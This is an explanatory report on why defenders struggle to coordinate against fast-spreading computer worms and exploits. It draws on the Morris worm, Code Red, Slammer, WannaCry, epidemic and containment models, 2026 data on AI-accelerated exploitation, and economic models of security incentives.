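# Coordinating defences and governance against rapidly spreading digital threats

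## Rapidly spreading digital threats and who responds to them

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human action. Worms are the clearest example of digital threats that can spread around the world in minutes or days. The software companies, network operators and governments that have to stop these threats often take weeks to decide and act. The problem dates from 2 November 1988, when Robert T. Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm that disrupted much of the Internet overnight. Eugene Spafford, who helped to fight the worm from Purdue University, calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.

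### The Morris worm

The Internet of 1988 was a research network of about 60,000 computers. The worm could run on only two kinds of them, Sun 3 and VAX machines with versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's, but those were common. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, reconstructed how it got in. There were four routes:

- Sendmail, the program that routed mail, had a debugging mode in which a sender could put commands where the recipient's address belonged, and the receiving machine would run them.
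- Fingerd, which answered queries about a machine's users, read incoming text into a space of 512 bytes without checking its length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the overflow made the machine run instructions hidden in the text.
- Many passwords were easy to guess. The worm tried each account name forwards and backwards, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own dictionary. Some sites reported that more than half of their passwords fell this way.
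- Users could list other machines as "trusted", and anyone coming from a trusted machine needed no password.

Once inside a new machine, the worm compiled a 99-line program there. That program connected back to the attacking machine and fetched the rest of the worm. The new copy then searched the new machine's network tables and mail-forwarding files for the names of other machines to attack.

Morris had included a check to limit the number of copies running on each machine, but one copy in seven skipped it, and timing errors made it fail on busy machines. Copies piled up until the machines stalled. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, judged this flaw critical to the worm's failure because the overload alerted administrators. The worm destroyed no data, but experts told the General Accounting Office (GAO), the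 audit agency of the US Congress, that a slightly better program could have erased files or gone undetected for weeks.

Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, which originated when people at MIT told a television crew that perhaps a tenth of their 2,000 machines had the worm, and reporters applied that fraction to the whole Internet. Eichin and Rochlis call the infection rate "a pure guess". GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) also cites a Harvard researcher who asked users directly and arrived at 1,000 to 3,000, which fits Spafford's figure of under 5 per cent of machines. This lower range seems more believable. GAO said there was no official count partly because no organisation was responsible for making one.

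The same was true of the response. Each site looked after its own computers, each of more than 500 networks ran its own operations, and no agency was in charge of the whole. The people who stopped the worm were mostly university programmers who already knew one another. Berkeley issued a first patch for sendmail before six on Thursday morning, about thirteen hours after the worm was released. Spafford forwarded the warning to more than thirty administrators, and the group grew into a mailing list of over 300. By Friday evening most sites were clean.

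The response to the Morris worm was fast, but informal cooperation was not enough because warnings and findings often arrived late or not at all. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, a Harvard programmer whom Morris had telephoned posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm, but overloaded machines and networks delayed it by well over 24 hours. At 8:07, Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the fingerd attack and emailed his colleagues, who did not read the message for more than twelve hours. Two programmers at Purdue made the same discovery around six that evening, but a mail fault kept their explanation from leaving the campus. MIT worked it out independently an hour later. Meanwhile, the worm was reinfecting machines with the sendmail patch through other routes, a risk that Berkeley and MIT had known about for twelve hours but had not published.

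Many sites tried to quarantine themselves by cutting off their mail, which closed one of the worm's routes but left the others open. Cutting off mail also hindered the response by blocking messages that explained the cure, because defenders were coordinating over the network under attack. Eichin and Rochlis found that shutdowns at major mail-forwarding machines delayed critical messages by as much as twenty hours.

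Six days after the release, more than 75 researchers and officials met to work out what had been missing. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) lists eleven recommendations. They include a coordination centre where sites could report problems and get solutions, an emergency channel over telephone lines, a response team with the right specialists arranged in advance, and a way to check that a patch came from its supposed author and contained nothing malicious. Los Alamos National Laboratory had needed such a check, because it received conflicting fixes, had no Unix expert on site, and could not tell which fix to trust. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency founded the first response team. Eichin and Rochlis, who attended the meeting, doubted that the recommendations would be effective and noted that no software vendors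 had come.

### The basic terms

Defenders disagreed about whether to call the program that spread across the Internet in 1988 a worm or a virus. Spafford defined a worm as a program that runs independently and passes a full working copy of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and runs only when someone runs that program. Eichin and Rochlis argued by analogy with biology that "virus" was the better word, and GAO used it because the public did. Spafford's distinction is the useful one for planning a defence because a worm, unlike a virus, can spread without anyone running an infected program.

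Fingerd illustrates several other terms. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, here the missing check on length. An *exploit* is code or a method that uses the flaw, here the 536-byte string. A *patch* is a software change that removes the flaw; Berkeley's replaced the careless reading routine with one that had a limit. The *payload* is the part of a malicious program that does what the attacker ultimately wants, such as encrypting files; Morris's worm carried none. A *botnet* is a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls, typically to send spam or flood a target with traffic, and worms are one way to build one.

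*Zero-day* has two meanings. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, uses the word for vulnerabilities that the maker does not know about. More broadly, it means a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. The broader meaning suits the study of coordination better, because the person running the machine is equally exposed whether or not the maker knows about the flaw. For example, during an earlier release of Sendmail, several people told Berkeley that the software's debugging mode was on by default, but Berkeley still had no patch ready on the night the Morris worm exploited it.

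### What makes a threat spread rapidly

Here, a threat is said to spread rapidly when each victim helps it reach the next. An attacker who breaks into one machine an hour by hand has ten victims after ten hours. If every infected machine instead infects one more each hour, one infected machine becomes 1,024 in the same time. The attacker's own labour limits the damage in the first case, but in the second the growth continues, whatever the attacker does, until vulnerable machines run short or somebody intervenes. A worm that uses an AI model to choose its attacks also meets this definition, which doesn't depend on how the program chooses them.

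Some email viruses need a click to spread. When the victim opens an attachment, the program mails itself to everyone in the victim's address book. Halstead and Righetti count such programs as worms, and they caused many of the famous outbreaks around 2000. Under the stricter definition they are not worms, since a person has to act at every step. They still spread rapidly because each victim supplies the next set of targets. The need for a click slows them to the pace at which people read their mail and gives defenders two extra places to intervene, the mail provider and the reader.

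Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. When criminals break into each company separately and plant it by hand, it fails the test for a rapidly spreading threat, however much harm it does, because one company's infection doesn't cause the next. Inside a company, intruders may use one machine to reach the rest, which can look like spreading, but people are steering the attack and it stops when they do. Ransomware can also pass the test, as the WannaCry worm did in 2017 by moving from machine to machine without anyone's help.

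A published exploit that thousands of attackers adopt within a day also falls strictly outside the definition, because the victims don't spread it and only the number of people who have the method grows. For whoever has to respond, though, the difference is small, since every unpatched machine is in danger at once and only hours remain to act. GAO described a slower case from 1988. Berkeley had sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program that October, and in November and December intruders looked for machines that lacked it. GAO called this a race between the intruders and the people installing the fix, a race that publishing the fix had helped to start. Attackers can also build a published exploit into a worm, which does meet the definition. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two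 months two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, were using them. It seems right to discuss published exploits here even though they fall outside the definition.

### Who has to act

Six kinds of parties help stop a rapidly spreading digital threat. A *platform* here means a service or system that others must go through to reach users, such as an operating system, a mail provider or a software registry.

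| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Software makers | Their source code, and the flaws that people report to them | The product itself; where the code is secret, usually nobody else can write the patch |
| Operators of machines | How their own machines behave | Whether to patch, disconnect or change passwords, and when |
| Network providers | Traffic between machines, but seldom its purpose | Connections, which they can filter or cut |
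| Platforms | What passes through their service, across many users | Who and what may use the service, and its default settings |
| Response teams | Reports from many sites | Little directly; they advise, connect people and publish warnings |
| Governments | Their own systems, and whatever others report to them | Laws, prosecutions, funding and their own machines |

The party that understands a threat is rarely the one that controls the affected machines. In 1988 the Defense Communications Agency monitored the military part of the Internet throughout the worm attack. According to the National Computer Security Center, the agency's operations centre could not identify the worm because its spread looked like routine activity. The agency learned of the worm when people telephoned early on Thursday morning.

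Software vendors could fix the flaws, but they could not always reach the users who needed the fixes. Officials of one large vendor told GAO that a single fix required about twelve patches, one for each combination of hardware and software version. Sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars, and the company might not know who the customer was if a contractor had sold the system. The vendor also checked each patch for new flaws because its reputation depended on it. These are reasonable grounds for delay, and more than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and fingerd.

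Operators had direct access to the machines, but many of them were researchers who did the job part-time, and some sites did not know who their system managers were. Even sites that were willing to patch sometimes left machines unpatched. In the file-transfer break-ins, the research company Mitre had patched many of its computers but missed the one that the intruders found. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had patched every machine that ran Berkeley's software, but it had no source code for its other computers, so it had to wait for a vendor that had not yet produced a patch.

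### Four instruments

Markets, standards, platform policy and regulation can all push these parties to do their share. They differ in who sets the rule and in what happens to someone who ignores it. A ban on passwords found in a dictionary, which would have slowed the Morris worm, can serve as an example for all four.

In a market, nobody sets a common security rule. A site that allows weak passwords bears its own losses, and if the weakness is visible, customers may pay the site less and insurers may charge it more. Losses from the 1988 Internet worm were small, at $72,500 for NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 for Livermore, mostly in staff time.

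A standard is a specification or list of requirements that a technical body publishes and others can choose to adopt. The dictionary rule already had roughly this status in 1988. It was well-known good practice, but a National Science Foundation official told GAO that too few sites followed it.

Whoever runs a system that others depend on sets platform policy and enforces it by excluding those who don't comply. Spafford proposed that the program for setting passwords should reject dictionary words. If the maker of the operating system builds that in, users have to comply to get an account, so no one has to persuade them.

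Regulation comes from a legislature, or an authority acting under its powers, and carries legal penalties. A law could fine organisations that permit weak passwords, but American law in 1988 did not. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 targeted intruders and did not define "access", and by then no prosecutor had used it in a case involving a worm.

The same text can serve as different instruments. A password standard becomes regulation when a statute makes it binding, and platform policy when an operating system will not run without it. The type of instrument also doesn't depend on who issues it. On the Thursday of the worm, the Defense Communications Agency cut the mail links between the military network and the research network for almost a day. Although the agency was part of the government, it threatened nobody with a penalty and simply shut a connection it ran.

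## How fast threats spread and how fast defenders act

### The epidemic model

A worm that doubles every hour cannot keep doubling, because it runs out of fresh machines. Epidemiologists describe this pattern with the SI model, named after the "susceptible" and "infected" members of a population. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β the rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. Then:

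di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The left side is the speed at which the infected share grows. The factor i is there because every infected machine looks for victims, and the factor 1 − i because an attempt counts only if it lands on a machine that is still healthy. At the start nearly all of them are healthy, so growth is exponential, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/β, or about 0.69/β. Near the end most attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and growth dies away. Solving the equation gives the time a worm needs to get from a share i₀ to a share i:

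t = (1/β) × ln[ i(1 − i₀) / (i₀(1 − i)) ]

The standard example of a fast-spreading threat is Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003. Accounts usually give a doubling time of about 8.5 seconds and about 75,000 infected machines. That doubling time makes β about 0.082 per second. Starting from a single machine, the model reaches 90 per cent after 165 seconds. About half of that time passes before the worm has infected 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines, or about 750 computers worldwide. A defender who first notices the worm at that point has just over 80 seconds before it reaches 90 per cent.

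The same accounts say that Slammer actually took about ten minutes to reach 90 per cent. The model's prediction differs because it holds β constant. Slammer fitted into one small packet of data, and infected machines sent out copies as fast as their connections allowed, without waiting for replies. Within a few minutes, before defenders could slow the worm, the copies were clogging the links they travelled over, so each machine reached fewer new victims per second.

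For a worm that picks its targets at random, *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) gives β as rN/2³², where r is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) was the number of possible Internet addresses at the time. A worm that exploits a flaw in popular software therefore spreads faster, as well as being able to infect more machines, because more of its random guesses reach a vulnerable machine.

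The test case was Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001 and infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. With 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten attempts per second from each infected machine, β is about three per hour, so an early infected machine takes about twenty minutes to find its next victim. The model then reaches 90 per cent of vulnerable machines in about five hours, so the simulated worm spread faster than the real one.

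Luck also matters early on, when a few good guesses can make the whole outbreak happen earlier. After four hours, the average simulated outbreak had reached 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines, but a planner would have to allow for 80 per cent to be 95 per cent sure of covering the actual spread. Moore and colleagues used this 95 per cent standard throughout because they reasoned that a defence designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail.

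### Warhol and flash worms

Code Red and Slammer both searched for victims at random, which wastes most of the early phase. By 2002 researchers were asking how much faster a worm could spread if its author prepared better. One answer was a hit-list, a list of probable victims that the attacker compiles in advance. A worm that starts with a hit-list infects thousands of machines almost at once and skips the slow early growth.

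Moore and colleagues credit Nicholas Weaver with the idea of the "Warhol worm", named after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame. It starts with a hit-list of machines to attack, and its copies divide up the rest of the search so that they don't keep trying the same addresses. In simulation, it infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about fifteen minutes. A "flash worm" starts with a list of almost every vulnerable machine on the Internet, so it has hardly any searching to do. Weaver and two colleagues estimated that it could finish spreading in less than thirty seconds.

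"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" argues that a flash worm could spread in about thirty seconds, too fast for any response that involves human decisions. This seems right, because people would have to notice the outbreak, work out what the worm attacks, choose a countermeasure and distribute it. Berkeley took about thirteen hours to produce its first patch against the Morris worm.

The estimate is uncertain because it assumes an accurate list and connections that don't clog, and clogging is what slowed Slammer. But the conclusion would still hold if a flash worm ran twenty times slower than predicted, because it would finish in ten minutes. Worms that use AI models to choose their attacks will probably spread more slowly than this, since each copy has more work to do.

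### What containment would take

Defenders can reduce the number of vulnerable machines beforehand, repair machines during an outbreak, or block the worm's traffic. Moore and colleagues studied blocking because a computer can recognise a worm's traffic without understanding the flaw it exploits, so blocking could plausibly be automated. They asked how good any blocking system would have to be to contain a worm.

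The simulation gave the system a reaction time, which covered detecting the worm, telling everyone who took part, and switching on the block. It then counted infections after 24 hours, roughly the least time in which specialists could prepare and distribute a cure. The simulated defenders had two ways to block:

- A blacklist contains the addresses of infected machines, and everyone drops traffic from them. The list needs a new entry for every new victim.
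- A content filter drops any traffic that contains a pattern characteristic of the worm. One infection is enough to supply the pattern, which then works against every copy.

Suppose first that every machine on the Internet takes part. A blacklist then limits a Code Red-like worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines if defenders react in under twenty minutes. An infected machine needs twenty minutes to find its next victim, so a faster reaction cuts it off before it infects another. If the reaction takes two hours or more, the worm infects every vulnerable machine within the day. Content filtering still works with any reaction time below two hours.

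Faster worms leave defenders less time. To keep a worm that makes 100 attempts per second from infecting more than a tenth of the vulnerable machines, defenders have three minutes with a blacklist and eighteen with a filter. At 1,000 attempts per second, even the filter has to be in place within two minutes. Filtering is also less effective if the worm changes its appearance with each infection, because one pattern no longer catches every copy. In the extreme case, filtering is no better than a blacklist.

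Participation mattered as much as speed. Moore and colleagues mapped the 11,582 separately run networks that made up the Internet on the day of Code Red and placed the infected machines on the map. They then gave only some networks a filter, with the two-hour reaction time that had been sufficient before. When three-quarters of all networks, chosen at random, filtered their own customers' traffic, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. When the forty best-connected Internet providers filtered all traffic crossing their networks, it reached less than 5 per cent.

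The large providers do better because they carry other people's traffic. The ten largest were on almost 90 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines. This seems like the most encouraging result in the study for anyone organising a defence, since agreement is plausible among forty companies but not among eight thousand.

It holds only for a slow worm. With the hundred largest providers filtering and a worm that makes 100 attempts per second, the system could not keep infections below 18 per cent, however quickly it reacted. Those providers covered 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks, but a fast worm could still do that much damage through the remaining 0.3 per cent. A defence against fast worms therefore needs nearly complete participation and machines that act within minutes. Both methods can block innocent traffic by mistake, and nobody has time to check a filter that goes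 live this quickly.

These simulations model the Internet of 2001, and the exact percentages don't carry over to today's. The simulated worms also attack machines that anyone on the Internet can reach directly. But the dependence on reaction time and coverage follows from exponential growth, and there is no obvious reason it would have disappeared.

### Whether patches can outrun a worm

Blocking only buys time for repair. Code Red spread in fourteen hours, but it took sixteen days to fix the flaw on most machines, and thousands still had it after six weeks. Moore and colleagues thought people would always need days to design and test a patch, and that installing patches automatically across hundreds of thousands of organisations would require more trust and coordination than existed in 2003.

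In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) asked what automatic patching could achieve. In their design, dedicated servers pass alerts to one another, and each server that receives an alert filters worm traffic and supplies patches to the machines in its part of the network. They found that the final number of infected machines grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate.

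A simplified case shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose a finished patch is available when the outbreak starts, and each vulnerable machine installs it after a random wait that averages w. The worm's supply of victims then shrinks over time, and an outbreak that began on one machine ends with about e^(βw) infected machines, as long as that is a small part of the total. For the simulated Code Red, with β at three per hour:

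| Average wait for the patch | Machines infected in the end |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 20 |
| 2 hours | about 400 |
| 3 hours | about 8,000 |

Each extra hour of delay multiplies the damage by twenty. For Slammer, defenders would have to act after an average of about a minute to keep the worm to about 130 machines. With an average delay of two minutes, it would infect close to 18,000.

This is why Vojnovic and Ganesh consider automatic patching feasible only if something limits how fast machines can scan for others. Because the rate β multiplies the wait in the exponent, a limit that makes the worm ten times slower allows the patch to take ten times as long. Moore and colleagues describe one such proposal, in which every computer restricts how often it contacts machines that are new to it. They thought it could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten with little harm to ordinary use, if everyone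 adopted it. Vojnovic and Ganesh also found that the required patch rate rises only logarithmically with the number of servers, so the system could grow large without becoming much harder to run.

In theory, defenders can therefore outpace a worm of moderate speed, but only when the patch exists before the worm does, as it did in 2017.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya later exploited. The Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit for it in April. WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and NotPetya on 27 June, 105 days after it. During Code Red, most machines had the fix within sixteen days, so by that standard defenders had plenty of time to install the patch before either attack.

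The formula for β shows why patching most machines is not enough. If nine out of ten owners install a patch, N and β both fall to a tenth of their former values. A worm that searches at random then spreads a tenth as fast, but in the model it still eventually reaches every unpatched machine. For a flaw in Windows, that would be a very large number of computers.

The bottleneck in defending against WannaCry was the adoption of an existing patch. The patch was available before the outbreak, but operators had not installed it, often for understandable reasons such as the fear of breaking systems they depended on. NotPetya is stronger evidence of slow adoption in one respect, because it came more than six weeks after WannaCry had shown what the flaw could do. But it also weakens the case, because NotPetya collected login details from infected machines and used them to enter others, including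 patched ones. A single unpatched computer could therefore endanger an organisation that had done nearly everything right.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both attacks could have been worse. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch. The program tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got a response. A security researcher studying the worm registered the address, and the attack halted after seven hours with little coordination among defenders. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, though it still caused severe harm elsewhere.

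Halstead and Righetti think that, with modest changes to the code, either attack could plausibly have cost on the order of $100 billion. This figure is much less certain than the other two because it concerns events that didn't happen, and they describe their estimates as guides to the order of magnitude. Still, the kill switch was a mistake by the attackers, and defenders can't count on the next attackers repeating it.

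### The race in 2026

In 2017 operators had about two months between the patch and the first worm. The usual measure of this margin today is the mean time to exploit, the average number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. Google's threat intelligence group put it at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, attacks came before the patch. According to Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the latest figure is a sign that exploitation before the patch has become routine.

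The trend is striking, but the average is easy to misread. It can fall below zero only because it includes zero-days, some of which attackers use long before the maker has a patch. A defence based on patching depends on how long an operator has once a patch is out, and the average is a poor measure of that. It also covers only the tiny minority of flaws that somebody attacked.

Google's threat intelligence group published more recent data on 30 September in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 is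 known to have been attacked.

Most of the growth seems to come from flaws that were already public. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to eleven, while all exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 a month to about 18. Google's researchers cautiously suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and turn them into exploits more quickly. Their caution is warranted because the monthly counts are small enough for one busy group of attackers to shift them, as reported in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). The split between new and known flaws may not be stable, since August had 22 zero-days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

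The September coverage includes one case but no new average for the time from disclosure to attack. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within seven. An operator who patched as quickly as the typical Code Red victim would have been more than a week too late.

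Attackers can move this quickly because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the lines that differ point to the problem. This used to take skilled people a lot of time. In November 2026 Google reported on an AI system that does it without human involvement. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found the system on a server its operator had left open to the Internet. It ran around the clock, comparing versions of popular website software, writing attacks and launching them at sites that hadn't updated. Although the system was not a worm, it removes much of the human labour that used to limit attacks of this kind.

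The same report covers two flaws in a print-management system, disclosed in August. Security researchers using AI had working exploits within a day. On the fourth day, a security firm saw an attacker, probably using AI, targeting hundreds of organisations. Sometimes operators get no head start. For a set of flaws in the web programming language PHP, a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code were public before the official fix came out on 21 October, so attackers could start comparing the old and corrected code before operators had a fix to install.

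According to Google, the new tools are noisy, leave recognisable traces and sometimes pursue targets that don't exist. In the PHP case, hundreds of supposed exploits posted online did not work, though defenders still had to spend time testing them. These weaknesses are of little help to an operator who needs two weeks to install a patch.

In May, India's computer emergency response team asked organisations to fix flaws that attackers are already using on Internet-facing systems within twelve hours where feasible. Automatic updates can meet that deadline on many phones and laptops, but they can't help a machine whose maker has stopped issuing patches. When cyberattacks disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October, the manufacturer, Danfoss, said that most of the failed systems were older models that no longer received patches.

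## Why defenders are slow to act together

A machine whose maker has stopped issuing patches stays vulnerable even if its owner is willing to update it. Many other machines stay vulnerable although a patch exists, as happened before WannaCry. Their operators may not pay for the harm that infected machines do to others, may see little point in protecting themselves while their partners are unprotected, may not know that they are at risk, or may fear that the patch will break something. These causes need different remedies. A fine, for example, does little to change the behaviour of operators who don't know that they run the vulnerable program.

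### Costs that fall on others

An externality is a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others. When a hijacked home computer sends spam to a million strangers, the strangers bear most of the cost and the owner may not notice anything. Bauer and van Eeten (2009) point out in *Securing Cyberspace* that some insecurity is worth accepting, since protection costs money too. But owners who consider only their own costs will tend to spend too little on security.

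In 2007 researchers from Delft University of Technology and Michigan State University held 41 interviews in six countries with 57 professionals from Internet providers, hardware and software makers, and organisations that use their products. Bauer and van Eeten report that every kind of company or user in the study felt some of the consequences of its own security decisions, but often too weakly to change what it did.

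| Party | Costs it bore | Costs it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers | Support calls, complaints from other providers, blacklisting | Attacks from customers' machines that drew no complaint |
| Software makers | Writing, testing and distributing patches; damage to their reputation | Most of their users' losses from flaws |
| Banks | Compensation for customers who lost money to fraud | Comparatively little |
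| Home users and small businesses | Theft of their own data | Spam and attacks from their machines |

Internet providers changed their behaviour when their own costs rose. At first they refused to inspect customers' email, arguing that it was private and that customers should protect themselves. Then the growth of spam strained their networks, and customers with infected machines began phoning for help. Some providers estimated that each incoming call cost them about $12 and each outgoing call about $18. Other providers complained about malicious traffic and could block a provider that ignored them. The providers quietly dropped their objection and began to filter.

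But the cost of calls also gave providers a reason to ignore infections. Most estimated that only a few per cent of the infected machines on their networks ever led to a complaint. Telephoning the owners of the rest would have cost providers $18 a call to solve a problem that mostly hurt other people.

Incentives also worked fairly well in banking. Many banks compensated customers for online fraud, so they had a direct interest in preventing it, though they avoided the most secure systems because customers would have found them inconvenient. Software makers had mixed incentives. Bauer and van Eeten attribute the better security of successive versions of Windows to concern for reputation. But licences freed software makers from most liability, and a company that spent longer on testing risked losing the market to a faster rival.

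The largest unsolved externalities came from home users. When the Dutch internet provider XS4All offered its customers security services, fewer than 10 per cent signed up, and the company eventually switched some protections on by default.

The study relied on what professionals said about their own industries and did not measure how strong each incentive was. It also predates the boom in ransomware, which has probably shifted more of the harm onto the owners of infected machines. Externalities do not fully explain WannaCry, because organisations that had not installed the patch were risking their own files and so had a selfish reason to install it.

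### Protection that depends on a partner

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed mutual dependence in *Interdependent Security* (2003). Their game can be shown with two firms whose systems are connected, using numbers made up for illustration. Each firm loses 100 if a worm infects it. Without protection, it has a 50 per cent chance of catching the worm directly from the Internet. An infected firm passes the worm to its partner 80 per cent of the time. Protection costs 40 and stops only direct infection. The expected cost to a firm is then:

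| | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm protects** | 40 | 80 |
| **Firm does not protect** | 50 | 70 |

If both firms protect themselves, neither can catch the worm, and each pays only the 40 for protection. A firm that protects itself alone pays 40 and still has a 40 per cent chance of infection through its partner (80 per cent of 50 per cent), which adds 40 to its expected cost. An unprotected firm with a protected partner faces only the direct risk, at an expected cost of 50. If neither firm is protected, each has a 50 per cent chance of catching the worm directly. If it escapes direct infection, it still has a 40 per cent chance of catching the worm from its partner, so its total risk is 70 per cent.

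A firm that expects its partner to protect should also protect, because 40 is less than 50. If it expects the partner not to protect, it should save its money, because 70 is less than 80. It is therefore stable for both firms to protect or for neither to, and two sensible firms can remain at 70 each although both would prefer 40. With these numbers, a firm should protect only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to do so.

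The price of protection determines what kind of problem the firms have:

| Price of protection | Best choice for each firm |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | Protect, whatever the partner does |
| 30 to 50 | Protect only if the partner probably will |
| 50 to 70 | Don't protect, although both firms would be better off if both did |
| Above 70 | Don't protect; it would not pay even if both did |

Bauer and van Eeten call Internet security as a whole a prisoner's dilemma, and the two firms face one when the price of protection is 60. Each would gain by breaking a promise to protect, so somebody has to enforce the promise or pay the firms to keep it. At a price of 40, either a believable promise or a subsidy of slightly more than 10 to one firm is enough. The subsidy brings that firm's price below 30, so it protects whatever its partner does, and its partner then protects without a subsidy. Kunreuther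 and Heal call this effect tipping. The combined cost to the two firms and whoever pays the subsidy falls from 140 to 80.

Larger groups are harder to tip into protecting themselves. Suppose a firm has nine unprotected partners, each with a 40 per cent chance of infecting it. The firm has a 99 per cent chance of catching the worm from at least one of them, so protection against direct infection is worth only about 0.5 to it. That protection would be worth 50 if all nine partners were protected, but a single unprotected partner would reduce its value to 30, below the price of 40.

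In *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), Marc Lelarge studied large networks whose members choose how much to spend on security. He found that selfish investment is always inefficient, because each member stops spending when a little more would no longer pay for itself, even though it would still help the neighbours. This effect doesn't appear in the two-firm game, where protection is all or nothing. He also found that when one member's protection encourages others to protect themselves, the group typically has a coordination problem, and the bad outcome can be very costly. Economists call the ratio of the total cost under selfish choices to the lowest possible total cost the price of anarchy. For the two firms, the ratio in the bad outcome is 140/80, or 1.75.

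The game assumes that protection can't stop an infection that comes from a partner, so it fits some threats better than others. The assumption was partly true of NotPetya, which used stolen login details to enter patched machines. But a patch against a worm like Code Red works wherever the attack comes from. If the two firms could buy such a patch for 40, each would install it whatever the other did, because it removes an expected loss of at least 50. At a price of 60, only one would install it, because the other's expected loss would then fall to 50 and it would do better to free-ride. Mutual dependence is therefore a weak explanation for the slow patching before WannaCry. It probably explains more about defences that partners have to maintain together, such as limits on who may log in from each other's networks.

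### Whose effort counts

Hal Varian asked in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) whether a group's security depends on everyone's total effort, on its weakest member or on its best one.

When protection depends on the defenders' combined effort, as it does when they patch against a worm that searches for targets at random, every contribution helps a little. Varian showed that the defender with the most to gain relative to its costs tends to do the work while the others free-ride. The others will contribute only if they are paid or required to.

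When security depends on the weakest member, extra effort by anyone else is wasted. In Varian's model, every member then makes only as much effort as the one with the least to gain relative to its costs. Such groups become less secure as they grow. If each of a hundred machines has a 99 per cent chance of being up to date, there is only a 37 per cent chance that they all are. A company that wants to protect such a group should spend its money on the weakest member, or disconnect it.

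Sometimes one success is enough for everyone, as when a single researcher activated WannaCry's kill switch. In such cases the group needs only one member to do the work and tell the others. The risks are that everyone waits for someone else or that several people do the same work. In 1988, programmers at Berkeley, Purdue and MIT each had to work out the fingerd attack separately. AI tools may be making this duplication more common. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, have seen several cases in which a second researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of collecting them into batches.

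One outbreak can involve all of these situations. One capable team can write a patch, but slowing the worm takes many operators, and keeping it out of a company may require protecting every machine the company owns. The cooperation that produced patches overnight in 1988 is therefore poor evidence that operators will install patches quickly.

### Missing information

Home users neglect security partly because they can't see the damage. Many malware writers try not to disturb the machine they infect, so that its owner won't look for the cause. Bauer and van Eeten argue that these owners have a strong selfish reason to protect themselves, because a machine open to a spam program is also open to one that steals bank details. They conclude that the owners lack information more than incentives. If so, paying people to protect themselves will help less than showing them the risk or, as XS4All did,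 removing the need for a decision.

Organisations have a similar problem when they don't know what software they run. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), urged federal agencies in October 2026 to keep complete inventories and to demand a list of components from software vendors, MeriTalk reports. CISA gave federal agencies only three days to patch a recent flaw in OpenSSH, according to Hackaday, though in practice the flaw seems to affect mainly one version of Linux, called Alpine. An agency with a good inventory can find out in minutes whether it has anything to patch.

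Software makers have to work out which reported flaws are real. In the first months of 2026, they received many inaccurate reports from AI tools. Most reports are now valid, but the false ones have become harder to recognise, according to a speaker at the DEF CON security conference cited in Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* (2026). She said maintainers sometimes find it easier to change the code than to check whether the flaw is real.

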